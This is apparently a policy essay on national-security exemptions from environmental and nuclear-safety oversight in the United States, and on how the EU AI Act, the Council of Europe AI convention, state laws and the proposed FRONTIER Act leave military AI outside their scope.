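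The Endangered Species Committee consists of six senior federal officials and a member from each affected state. It "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security, so in practice the secretary decides. The Safe Drinking Water Act also allows exemptions. The Congressional Research Service describes a clause under which they last one year and can be renewed, while GAO lists a different clause with no time limit.

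None of these laws defines what makes an activity a matter of paramount interest or national security, but some limit what the president can exempt. Under RCRA, for example, a lack of money can justify an exemption only if the president has asked Congress for the money and Congress has failed to provide it.

By 2008, presidents and defence secretaries had rarely used the exemption clauses in environmental laws. Breen found two exemptions for housing refugees, and a secret air base in Nevada had a yearly exemption from hazardous waste rules until 2004. The Navy had received two exemptions for sonar under the marine mammal law and one under the coastal law. The Department of Defense had never invoked the clauses in the Clean Air Act or CERCLA, and had never used RCRA's clause for training. GAO found that the department had received every exemption it requested. Either the laws seldom interfered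 with training, or the clauses were too much trouble to use.

### The Pentagon's proposals of 2002

The Department of Defense considered it onerous to request a separate exemption from environmental laws for each of the vast number of exercises it runs at hundreds of installations. One-year exemptions also don't suit ranges that units use every year. In 2002, the department therefore asked Congress to change six environmental laws permanently, in a package called the Readiness and Range Preservation Initiative.

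The department mainly argued that troops must train as they intend to fight. Closing one beach may not matter much, but officials feared that restrictions would accumulate until exercises no longer resembled war. They also objected to the word "exemptions" and called most of the proposals clarifications.

Congress agreed to change three of the laws, including the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. In March 2002 a federal judge had ruled that the Navy was breaking that act by harming birds during live-fire training on Farallon de Medinilla, an island in the western Pacific. Congress then allowed unintentional harm to birds during military training. If an exercise might seriously reduce a species' population, the armed forces must work out protective measures with the Fish and Wildlife Service, and the Secretary of the Interior can withdraw the permission.

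The next year's defence law barred the Secretary of the Interior from designating military land as critical habitat (an area that a threatened species needs) if the base had an approved conservation plan that benefited the species. The Fish and Wildlife Service said this mostly confirmed what it already did. The law also created the marine mammal exemption in the table and required stronger evidence of harm before a military exercise would count as harassing whales or dolphins.

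Congress refused the other three changes. The Clean Air Act proposal would have given the forces three years to fit their emissions into a state's clean-air plan after moving aircraft or vehicles there. The other two would have excluded munitions on a working range from the definitions of "solid waste" in RCRA, the waste law, and "release" in CERCLA, the clean-up law. Plaintiffs in Alaska had sued, arguing that firing a shell onto a range counts as dumping waste. The department feared that if such a suit succeeded, it might have to clean up a range each time a shell landed.

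The eight state attorneys general who testified in 2002 knew of no case in which any of these three laws had harmed readiness. They thought the new definitions would apply far beyond working ranges. A shell that landed on a range would not count as waste even after the range closed, so states would probably lose authority over unexploded munitions on 16 million acres of former ranges. At Pueblo Chemical Depot in Colorado, TNT washed out of old artillery shells had travelled more than two miles through the groundwater and contaminated drinking wells. The attorneys general thought this pollution would also fall outside the law, although it did not come from target practice. Their fear was reasonable, because courts read waivers narrowly.

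The department repeated the three requests for several years. Its bill for fiscal year 2009 no longer included them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008).

### What auditors found on the ranges

In 2002, 2003 and 2008, GAO examined how environmental rules affected training. For the 2008 audit, it visited 17 training sites, chosen partly because they were known to have problems. It also read two years of readiness reports from active combat units of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps.

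The auditors did find lost training:

- At the Barry M. Goldwater Range in Arizona, the Air Force cancelled 72 of 878 F-16 exercises in 2004 because endangered Sonoran pronghorn, which resemble antelope, were in the target area.
- At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, new bald eagle nests led the Navy to cancel special forces exercises eight times in about three years.
- At Camp Pendleton in California, Marines could use only about 6 per cent of 17 miles of beach for major landings, partly because of protected species. To avoid disturbing the ground, they planted flags where they would have dug foxholes.
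- On San Clemente Island, also in California, a ban on firing illumination rounds in the fire season, usually eight months a year, meant that some sailors did not practise with them until after they deployed.

Trainers elsewhere told units to treat closed areas as minefields or holy sites, which troops also have to avoid in war.

In their readiness reports, units attributed poor training to problems such as too few people or too little equipment, not to any of these restrictions. In 2005 GAO had also found ranges with faulty communications, impassable tank trails and outdated targets. Repairing these ranges might have helped training more than a new exemption would.

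But the readiness reports are weaker evidence than they look. Commanders did not have to record environmental restrictions, and many left them out because a workaround had let them complete the required training. A Marine who plants a flag instead of digging a foxhole meets the requirement but does not learn how long it takes to dig in wet sand. The reports therefore could not show the gradual loss of realism that worried the department. GAO had criticised this gap in 2002, and in 2008 the services were still building systems to fill it. Officials at several bases complained that an Army system being tested exaggerated the restrictions.

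The evidence against the three changes Congress refused is stronger. The department could not give GAO any example of the air, waste or clean-up laws hampering training. Before the 2005 round of base closures, it had asked the services whether moving forces into areas with polluted air would be a problem, and they said it would not. The Army did restrict firing at Fort Richardson in Alaska, but it chose to do so itself in 1991, after a study linked shells containing white phosphorus to the deaths of waterfowl. GAO concluded that the department had not made a sound case. The department replied that it had explained the risks as far as feasible.

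GAO also found no case in which the new rules on birds and habitat had harmed a species, and the pronghorn population on the Goldwater Range grew from an estimated 58 in 2004 to 68 in 2006. The effect of the sonar exemptions on whales was still unclear. Narrow exemptions that come with conservation duties may therefore do little damage.

### Bombs at Vieques and sonar off California

Judges are reluctant to stop military training even when the military has no exemption. Puerto Rico's governor, Carlos Romero Barceló, and residents of the island of Vieques sued the Navy for dropping bombs in the water off Puerto Rico without a water permit. The trial judge let the bombing continue while the Navy applied for a permit, because he found that the bombs had done no appreciable harm to the water and that stopping the exercises would seriously harm the country. An appeals court thought the law required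 him to stop the bombing until the Navy had its permit.

In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, 8–1. Justice Byron White wrote that a judge who finds a violation does not have to halt the activity at once and may choose another order that will bring about compliance. The judge would have to reconsider if it became clear that the Navy would not get a permit. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress had already forbidden discharges without a permit. White relied on the ordinary law of injunctions, which also applies to companies, so the ruling did not give the military special treatment.

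The Court deferred to the military more openly in a dispute over sonar. The Navy uses mid-frequency active sonar to find quiet diesel submarines, and its loud pulses can disturb or injure whales. In January 2007 the Secretary of Defense exempted all major exercises with this sonar from the marine mammal law for two years. That one decision covered a whole class of training, which weakens the department's complaint that exemptions are too onerous.

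The exemption did not protect the Navy from other laws. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued over exercises off Southern California because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. In January 2008 a judge restricted the exercises. President George W. Bush then exempted them from the coastal law. The law on impact statements has no general exemption for national defence, so the White House's environmental council approved a substitute procedure for emergencies. The judge ruled there was no emergency, and an appeals court upheld the restrictions in February.

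The Navy challenged two of the restrictions before the Supreme Court. One required it to turn off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the other required it to reduce the power in sea conditions that carry sound unusually far. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Court lifted both. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that plaintiffs who want an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Even if NRDC had shown this, he thought the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh the harm. He gave great deference to senior officers who had sworn that the restrictions would undermine the exercises, though he added that military interests do not always prevail. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the Navy itself had predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals, including some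 8,000 cases of temporary hearing loss.

The ruling is poor evidence that the restrictions would have damaged readiness, because the Court deferred to the officers' predictions. It did not require proof that crews who trained under the restrictions became worse at finding submarines.

### National security exemptions since 2025

Recent exemptions have mostly helped private companies. One Clean Air Act clause lets the president exempt any industrial plant from limits on toxic emissions for up to two years at a time. The president must find that the technology to meet the limit is unavailable and that an exemption is in the interests of national security. In March 2025, EPA invited companies to apply by email, according to its *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*.

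In April 2025, President Donald Trump gave coal-fired power plants two more years to meet stricter limits due to take effect in July 2027, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Exempts Coal-Fired Power Plants from Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*. A proclamation for chemical plants followed in July and cited military readiness among its reasons (Federal Register (2025)). NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* counts seven uses of the clause in 2025 and none by any earlier president. Trump exempted more petrochemical plants in July 2026, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026).

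In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found that national security required an exemption from the Endangered Species Act for oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico. The Endangered Species Committee had granted only two exemptions before, in 1979 and 1992, neither for national security. Its members generally believed they could not refuse, and they approved the exemption unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The exemption covers current leases and new ones issued through 2029. Government scientists had warned that ships serving the industry could strike and kill Rice's whales, of which about 51 remain.

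Hegseth argued that lawsuits by environmental groups could halt Gulf oil and gas production and disrupt military operations. Some bases do get fuel directly from Gulf refineries, but the danger was speculative. When a court threw out an earlier wildlife assessment for Gulf drilling in 2024, regulators replaced it before the ruling took effect, so production never had to stop (Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026)).

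Environmental groups have challenged the exemption in court. In June the Justice Department replied, in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2026), that only the federal appeals courts may hear such a case. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'* (Farah, 2026) reports that another judge dismissed a lawsuit over the newer wildlife assessment the same month because the exemption had made it moot. A clause that leaves "national security" undefined and sets no time limit can evidently be used for purposes far removed from training. Still, Hegseth had to sign a finding that opponents could challenge, and the military exclusions in AI laws require no such finding.

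*US Military Plans Pacific Drills That May Harm Dolphins* (Shoaib, 2026) reports that the Navy is seeking an ordinary permit to use sonar and explosives around the Mariana Islands from July 2027 to July 2034. Regulators expect thousands of disturbances to marine mammals but no deaths. A seven-year permit largely resolves the old complaint that permits expire too soon for recurring training.

### How to measure lost training

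To settle the question, the services would have to record every planned exercise, whether it went ahead, whether it was made less realistic, the reason for any change, and how much any workarounds cost. The 72 cancelled F-16 exercises at the Goldwater Range are hard to judge because GAO did not report how many others bad weather or broken aircraft had stopped, or how many crews made up the training later.

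Even a complete list of cancellations would not show whether units fought less well. Researchers could study that at Camp Pendleton, where one beach closes for part of the year while the California least tern, an endangered bird, nests there. They could give the same landing test before deployment to Marine units that trained during the nesting season and similar units that trained outside it, with examiners who did not know when each unit had trained. They could similarly compare how quickly sonar crews find a submarine after training with and without shutdown rules.

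If the restricted units did clearly worse, the Pentagon would have the evidence it lacked in 2008. If they did equally well across many units and several kinds of task, the case for broad exemptions would be weak. Outside auditors would need access to the scores, which the services often keep secret.

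## Can oversight survive secrecy and an unwilling government?

GAO's auditors could at least read the armed services' readiness reports. In the 1990s, when former workers at an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, asked what they had been breathing there, the government would not even tell them the base's name. Such secrecy can make a safety law ineffective even when the law itself stays the same. A government can also defeat oversight by leaving a board's seats empty or cutting its staff.

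### The workers of Groom Lake

According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Area 51 saga heads to federal court*, the workers alleged that throughout the 1980s crews dumped drums of toxic waste in open trenches and set them on fire with jet fuel, and that nobody would give the workers protective clothing. Their lawyer, Jonathan Turley, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Area 51* (2013) that they called the smoke "London fog" and that many developed skin and breathing problems. Secrecy rules barred them from telling their doctors where they worked or what they might have inhaled. Two sheet-metal workers, Walter Kasza and Robert Frost, died at 73 and 57, and no court ever tested whether the smoke had harmed them.

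In 1994 the workers' side brought two citizen suits under RCRA, the hazardous waste law. The suits were named after the two men's widows. In *Frost v. Perry*, the plaintiffs accused the Air Force of illegally storing and burning waste. In *Kasza v. Browner*, they accused EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results, although RCRA requires EPA to inspect every federal hazardous waste site each year.

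The suit against EPA got results within months. EPA inspected the base from December 1994 to March 1995, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada in *Doe v. Browner*. The trial judge, Philip Pro, found that the inspection had happened because of the lawsuit. EPA finished its report in April, and the Air Force classified it, though Nevada officials with security clearances could also see it. In May the two agencies agreed on yearly inspections. The Air Force promised to keep giving EPA staff access to the base and its classified information, and to list its hazardous waste every two years.

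The suit against the Air Force failed because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit when there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The Supreme Court set out the rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about three civilians who had died in a bomber crash. The head of the department must claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and the judge decides whether the claim is justified. If the judge accepts it, the plaintiff cannot have the evidence, however badly they need it. The widows in *Reynolds* wanted the Air Force's accident report, which became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment.

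Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the state secrets privilege for Groom Lake on 21 February 1995, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1996). Her claim covered ten kinds of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She relied on the mosaic theory, which holds that an enemy can piece together a secret from facts that look harmless on their own. The Air Force therefore refused to confirm or deny that there was any hazardous waste at the base, and Helen Frost had to prove that there was to win her case. By the time Judge Pro ruled, EPA's inspectors had spent three months at the base. He read the Air Force's secret explanation and accepted that Frost's need for the evidence was compelling, but ruled against her.

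In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in both cases. It held that the very subject of Frost's suit was a state secret, and that Kasza's claims were moot because EPA had by then inspected the base. It also saw nothing wrong with the Justice Department assigning the same lawyers to defend the Air Force, which was the polluter, and EPA, which was its regulator. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in November 1998, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

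The workers never learned what the crews had burned, though disclosing some of it may have been harmless to national security. Aftergood (2006), in *Groom Lake-Related Environmental Data Found Online*, reported that the Air Force had published a manual for emergency crews that listed the toxic products of burning aircraft wreckage, including some of the information it had withheld in court. An enemy might still have learned something from a list of what the base burned and when, but a doctor treating a worker's lungs needed only the names of the chemicals.

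### Exemption or privilege

In the suit against EPA, Judge Pro ruled that RCRA required EPA to publish its inspection report, because the law had no exception for classified information. But RCRA does let the president grant exemptions, and the judge gave EPA time to request one. On 29 September 1995 President Bill Clinton exempted the base for one year from any waste rule that would require it to reveal classified information to unauthorised people, according to the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 95-45* (1995). Under this narrow exemption, the Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully and admit inspectors, much as the Justice Department had advised for the nuclear weapons plants in 1984.

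Clinton and President George W. Bush kept renewing the exemption, including in September 2003 (Federal Register, 2003). In the explanation he had to give Congress, Bush said little more than that the Air Force had classified the information properly and that releasing it would harm national security (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2002). A member of Congress could not have learned from this explanation whether anyone was still burning waste in trenches.

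Even so, a president had to sign the exemption every year. A department head can claim the state secrets privilege in a lawsuit without asking the president, never has to renew the claim and does not report it to Congress. Judge Wallace Tashima agreed with the outcome in *Kasza* but objected to this. He thought Congress had written RCRA's exemption clause so that one person would answer for keeping waste data secret, and that the privilege created a "wide and invisible diffusion of power". The other two judges held that the clause had not replaced the privilege. A legislature that agrees with Tashima could make a safety law's exemption clause the only way to withhold information the law requires an agency to collect.

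An exemption clause can also end a dispute that has little to do with secrets. In April 2026 President Donald Trump exempted Air Force fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from most of the Clean Water Act for a year, leaving two sections in force. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-07* (2026) mentions a pending environmental lawsuit over the training, as Clinton's exemption mentioned the Groom Lake suits. Clinton lifted only the duty to disclose, while Trump also lifted pollution rules and the penalties for breaking them.

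### What inspectors with clearances can do

In Hawaii, secrecy kept people from finding out whether a safety duty existed. The Navy built ammunition bunkers at West Loch, on Oahu, that could hold nuclear weapons, but would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to keep any there. Federal law requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead. A peace group sued because the Navy had not published a study of what a nuclear accident could do, and an appeals court ordered the Navy to write one that assumed the weapons would be stored there.

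The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that if the Navy did plan to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to study the environmental risks, but it could keep the study secret. Nobody could prove that the Navy owed a study without making it reveal its plans, which nobody could do. Rehnquist concluded that whether the Navy had obeyed the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny", so the courts could not check whether it had done a study or how good the study was.

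A judge can read secret documents alone, as Judge Pro did, but mainly to decide whether the lawsuit can continue. The other side cannot challenge them, and the judge has no staff to visit the site. An inspector with a clearance can watch the work, take samples and come back next year. Suppose an inspector at a secret base finds crews burning a classified aircraft coating in a trench. The inspector can require them to use a proper incinerator and wear masks, and the order and the coating's name can both stay secret. A court could order the same changes only after the workers had proved, without the secret evidence, that the coating existed.

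Groom Lake also shows the limits of secret inspection. EPA's inspectors presumably learned what was in the waste, but the workers and their doctors did not. The public still does not know whether the inspectors found violations or the Air Force corrected them. A law could require a cleared inspection body to give exposure records to doctors with security clearances, and to publish at least how many violations it found and how many remained uncorrected.

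### A safety board with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has clearances and a strong right of access to the weapons plants, but it has almost run out of members. When its chair's term ended in January 2025, the Board fell below the three members it needs for a quorum. It had also lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, under President Joe Biden, and has not had all five members since 2017, according to GAO. Acting chairman Thomas Summers left in October 2025. Patricia Lee was then the only member, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

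The rules on terms make this worse. A member's five-year term starts when the previous member's term ends, even if the seat is empty. Lee's nomination and confirmation took more than a year, so she had lost nearly two years of her term when she was sworn in. She cannot serve a second term. Unless somebody joins her, the Board will probably have no members by late 2027.

Members could once stay on after their terms ended. Congress restricted this in the defence law for 2020, partly to get rid of members who worked badly together. Now a member can usually stay only to preserve a quorum, and Summers could not stay because there was already no quorum.

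Without a quorum, the Board cannot send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation or hold a hearing. GAO found that after a year without a quorum, the Board can offer little more than non-binding advice. The secretary could always reject the Board's recommendations, but had to answer them.

The Board's staff can still inspect plants and write reports. Before leaving, Summers gave the staff authority to demand reports from the department. Department officials told GAO that the empty seats did not affect their daily dealings with the Board, but a Board member and some Board officials feared that the department would take the Board's letters less seriously.

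A dispute at Los Alamos shows how losing members has weakened the Board. The laboratory is upgrading its plutonium plant to make 30 plutonium warhead cores a year by 2030. According to Shetty, the Board reported on 10 October 2025 that the Department of Energy was putting new production capacity ahead of safety repairs. The delayed work included protection against fires after an earthquake. The Board also wanted ventilation that would keep working in an accident, because the department's preferred system could let unfiltered radioactive air escape. With three members, the Board could have turned these criticisms into a recommendation that the energy secretary had to answer.

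The Board has probably not recovered. It announced Lee's confirmation and arrival in 2024, but DNFSB's *Press Releases* lists no new member since. This is weak evidence, because the newest entry dates from October 2025 and the list may be out of date. If the seats stayed empty, the one-year limit passed in January 2026.

### Thirty people to check the Pentagon's weapons

The Pentagon's test office has a director, but it has lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though its legal duties stayed the same.

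The law gives the office some protection against neglect. The department can't start full-rate production of a major weapon until the director reports, so an overworked office that reports late delays the department's own weapons. But a small staff could meet every deadline by writing less thorough reports. Those reports would still meet the legal requirement, and Congress might not notice the problem until a weapon failed.

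### The president's power to dismiss

Congress has often tried to protect regulators by allowing the president to dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, and probably for many other regulators. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss a member of the FTC without giving any of the reasons the law required. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He argued that these are executive powers and that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected the commission.

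Anyone designing a new board to oversee the military may therefore have to choose between giving it power over the military and making it independent of the president. If the board can issue orders and fines, the president can probably dismiss its members at will. If it can only investigate and report, the law may still be able to protect them from dismissal. Roberts left that possibility open by citing an earlier case that distinguished suing to enforce the law from powers of "an investigative and informative nature". The Court has not said whether the powers of a body like the Safety Board are of the second kind.

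The ruling may also affect self-regulation. The Navy's reactor programme depends on a director who serves an eight-year term and can be removed early only if two secretaries agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss officials who work under a department head. If he can, the reactor director could lose some of the job security needed to refuse an admiral.

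The ruling does not affect state regulators, who do not work for the president, and it does not bind other countries. Britain's Parliament, for example, could still pass a law protecting the head of the Defence Safety Authority from ministers. Congress could also put an inspection body in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss alone. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such a body could report on a weapons plant but not shut it down.

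### Safeguards against neglect

| Arrangement | How secrecy weakens it | How an unwilling government weakens it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waiver and a state regulator | Inspectors without clearances cannot see the work | The president exempts the site, or the agency refuses a fine the law does not clearly name | The state |
| A board with clearances | It cannot publish everything it finds | The president leaves seats empty, or a secretary cuts the staff | Mostly Congress and specialists |
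| Courts | The judge dismisses the case | The government claims the privilege or appeals for years | The plaintiffs |

Unlike a refused fine or a dismissed lawsuit, an empty seat on a board usually gives nobody a reason to complain, because nobody misses a recommendation that the board never wrote. The most useful safeguards for a board are therefore rules that keep it working when the government does nothing.

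Holdover terms are the simplest of these. If members could stay until their successors arrived, a president who wanted to silence a board would have to dismiss them openly instead of waiting for their terms to end. But a bad member can also stay for years, which is why Congress restricted holdover terms at the Safety Board. Starting each five-year term on the day a member is sworn in would have fewer drawbacks, and would have given Lee nearly two more years.

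When a board loses its quorum, its powers could also pass automatically to its remaining members or senior staff. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as a way for the Senate to restrain agencies after *Slaughter*, because an agency without enough members cannot act. That makes sense for an agency that regulates companies, but much less for a board that watches the government, since the president can stop the board's work by nominating nobody. The law governing the Safety Board does roughly the opposite of what is needed, because it reduces the Board's powers after a year of vacancies.

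Money and staff need similar protection, which neither Britain's aviation regulator nor the Pentagon's test office had. A legislature could set a minimum number of inspectors, or pay for them with a fixed charge on each site they inspect. The EPA already charges federal agencies for its yearly hazardous waste inspections. A secretary who disliked a report could not reduce a fixed charge, though the charge can be too low or outlast its purpose.

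Reports sent directly to the legislature work only if somebody there reads them and has the votes to act. In 2019 the Safety Board's complaints to Congress led to a stronger right of access. The yearly reports on Groom Lake seem to have led to nothing, perhaps because they contained so little. A useful report would have to list the violations inspectors found, with a secret annex for members of Congress allowed to see it.

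A specific legal duty can help when both the president and Congress lose interest. The Groom Lake workers got inspectors into the base because RCRA required EPA to inspect it every year and let citizens sue if EPA did not. A law could require the Secretary of Energy to answer a safety finding within 45 days, even one from the Board's staff, and let the plant's neighbours sue if the secretary did not. The judge would only have to check whether the secretary had replied, which would not require access to secret information.

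## How AI safety laws leave militaries out

Hazardous waste law applied to the Air Force even at Groom Lake, but the main AI safety laws do not apply to armed forces in their military work. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention expressly exclude defence. In the United States, California's law and the leading bill in Congress have much the same effect through their definitions, although both cover companies that sell AI to the military.

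### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets safety rules for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. Under Article 2(3), none of this applies to AI systems sold, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers arms companies as well as armies.

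The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Recital 24, a note in the Act's preamble, explains what this means for dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company makes software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs.

- If the company sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply.
- If the company sells it to armies and police forces, the Act applies to the company, but not to an army's use of the software.
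- If an army lends its military version to the police, even temporarily, the police must make sure that it complies.
- If an army buys a version made for civilians, the army's use of it falls outside the Act.

The recital bases the exclusion partly on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and partly on public international law being the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in lethal force and other military activities. The second argument is a good reason to keep civilian regulators away from targeting decisions, but a weak reason to exclude a laboratory. Under the law of armed conflict, many countries have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. But that law does not cover how to protect a model's weights from theft, or whom to inform when a model escapes control in peacetime.

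Civil liberties groups objected mostly to the words "national security". In 2021 the European Commission had proposed excluding only systems for exclusively military purposes, but member states' governments widened the exclusion during negotiations. The groups feared that a government could avoid the Act by calling ordinary surveillance a security matter. A 2020 ruling by the European Court of Justice gave them some support. The Court held that governments could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when they ordered telephone companies to store customers' data. It distinguished such orders from work that a state's own agencies do directly.

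The Act's military exclusion may not fully cover general-purpose models. Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the Act's exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could argue that a company selling a powerful model only to European armies must still meet the Act's requirements for models. A government would probably reply that the same article protects its national security powers "in any event".

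### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

The convention places conditions on its exemption for national security but none on its exemption for defence. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

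The convention's drafters had little choice about excluding defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already does so in almost the same words. The convention's explanatory report adds that international law still applies to military AI. The statute explains why the Council cannot regulate military AI, but it does not show that outside regulation is unnecessary.

### California and New York

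California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Many of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override a duty to report to the state.

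New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the definitions of catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws largely matched the definition in a June 2026 federal draft. New York's law therefore probably has a similar gap. Even without that gap, intergovernmental immunity would stop a state from regulating the military's own models unless Congress agreed.

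### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of those colleagues, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

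The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and three levels of duties for companies. Companies at each level must also meet the duties of any lower level.

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a report when it releases a model, and tell the under secretary within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.
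- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the under secretary.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must let a licensed verification organisation assess its safety measures continuously.

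The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon such as a biological or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. As in California, the definition excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions this exclusion but gives no reason.

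### A defence laboratory trains a frontier model

Suppose a government-run Air Force laboratory uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model that will plan supply routes and analyse intelligence. The model runs only on a classified military network. Whether the laboratory owes any duty under the House bill depends on five definitions.

1. **Frontier model.** The model is large enough. It would also have been large enough if the laboratory had taken a company's model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 of its own, because the bill counts both. But the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a model that never leaves a military network arguably fails that test.
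2. **Frontier developer.** This means "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. The laboratory buys chips and electricity from companies, so someone could argue that it operates in commerce. The bill does not define "entity", though, and never names a defence agency.
3. **Large frontier developer.** The laboratory may well spend $1 billion on AI in three years. But it lives on money from Congress, which is not revenue in the ordinary sense, so it would almost certainly fall below both of the higher levels.
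4. **Deploy.** A developer deploys a model by making it available in commerce to a third party. An Air Force unit that receives the model from an Air Force laboratory is hardly a third party, so the laboratory would not have to publish a report on it.
5. **Catastrophic risk.** The exclusion for lawful federal activity removes at least the risks of using the model as the military intends.

The laboratory therefore probably has no duties under the bill. If thieves copied the weights, it would not have to tell the under secretary, whereas a company would have to do so within 72 hours.

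A court might still decide that the laboratory is an "entity" in commerce and the model is also in commerce. The laboratory would then have to report the theft, but nobody could penalise it for failing to do so. The bill contains no waiver of sovereign immunity, and under the clear-statement rule a court would not infer one from the word "entity". The bill relies on the US attorney general and state attorneys general to collect its fines, but the Justice Department does not sue other federal agencies, and immunity would block suits by the states.

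The exclusion for lawful federal activity is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, it covers only harm the government lawfully intends, such as a cyberattack on an enemy. An accident in which the model escaped the laboratory's control would still count as a catastrophic risk. On a broad reading, training and running the model are themselves lawful federal activities, so the exclusion covers accidents as well. The text supports the broad reading fairly well, because it excludes any risk "from" such activity. If Congress intends the narrow reading, it should state that accidents count as catastrophic risks.

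A contractor-run laboratory is a harder case. A private company runs Los Alamos for the Department of Energy, and that company operates in commerce and has revenue. The government could still argue that a model built for a federal weapons programme, on federal property, is not used in commerce. The bill does not mention government contractors, which makes litigation like that over pollution law more likely.

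### A company sells the same model to the military

Now suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years trains the same model and sells it to the Air Force. The company operates in commerce, the sale puts the model into commerce, and the Air Force is a third party. The company is a very large frontier developer and has the duties of all three levels.

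| Duty | Air Force laboratory | Company selling to the Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Report stolen weights or loss of control within 72 hours | Probably not | Yes, once it learns of the incident |
| Publish a report on the model | No | Yes, but it can delay publication |
| Follow a published safety framework and hire a yearly auditor | No | Yes |
| Report regularly on risks from its own internal use | No | Yes |
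| Accept continuous assessment by a licensed organisation | No | Yes |
| Obey an emergency order | Probably not | Yes |

The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation of its ordinary duties and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Someone who wilfully broke such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

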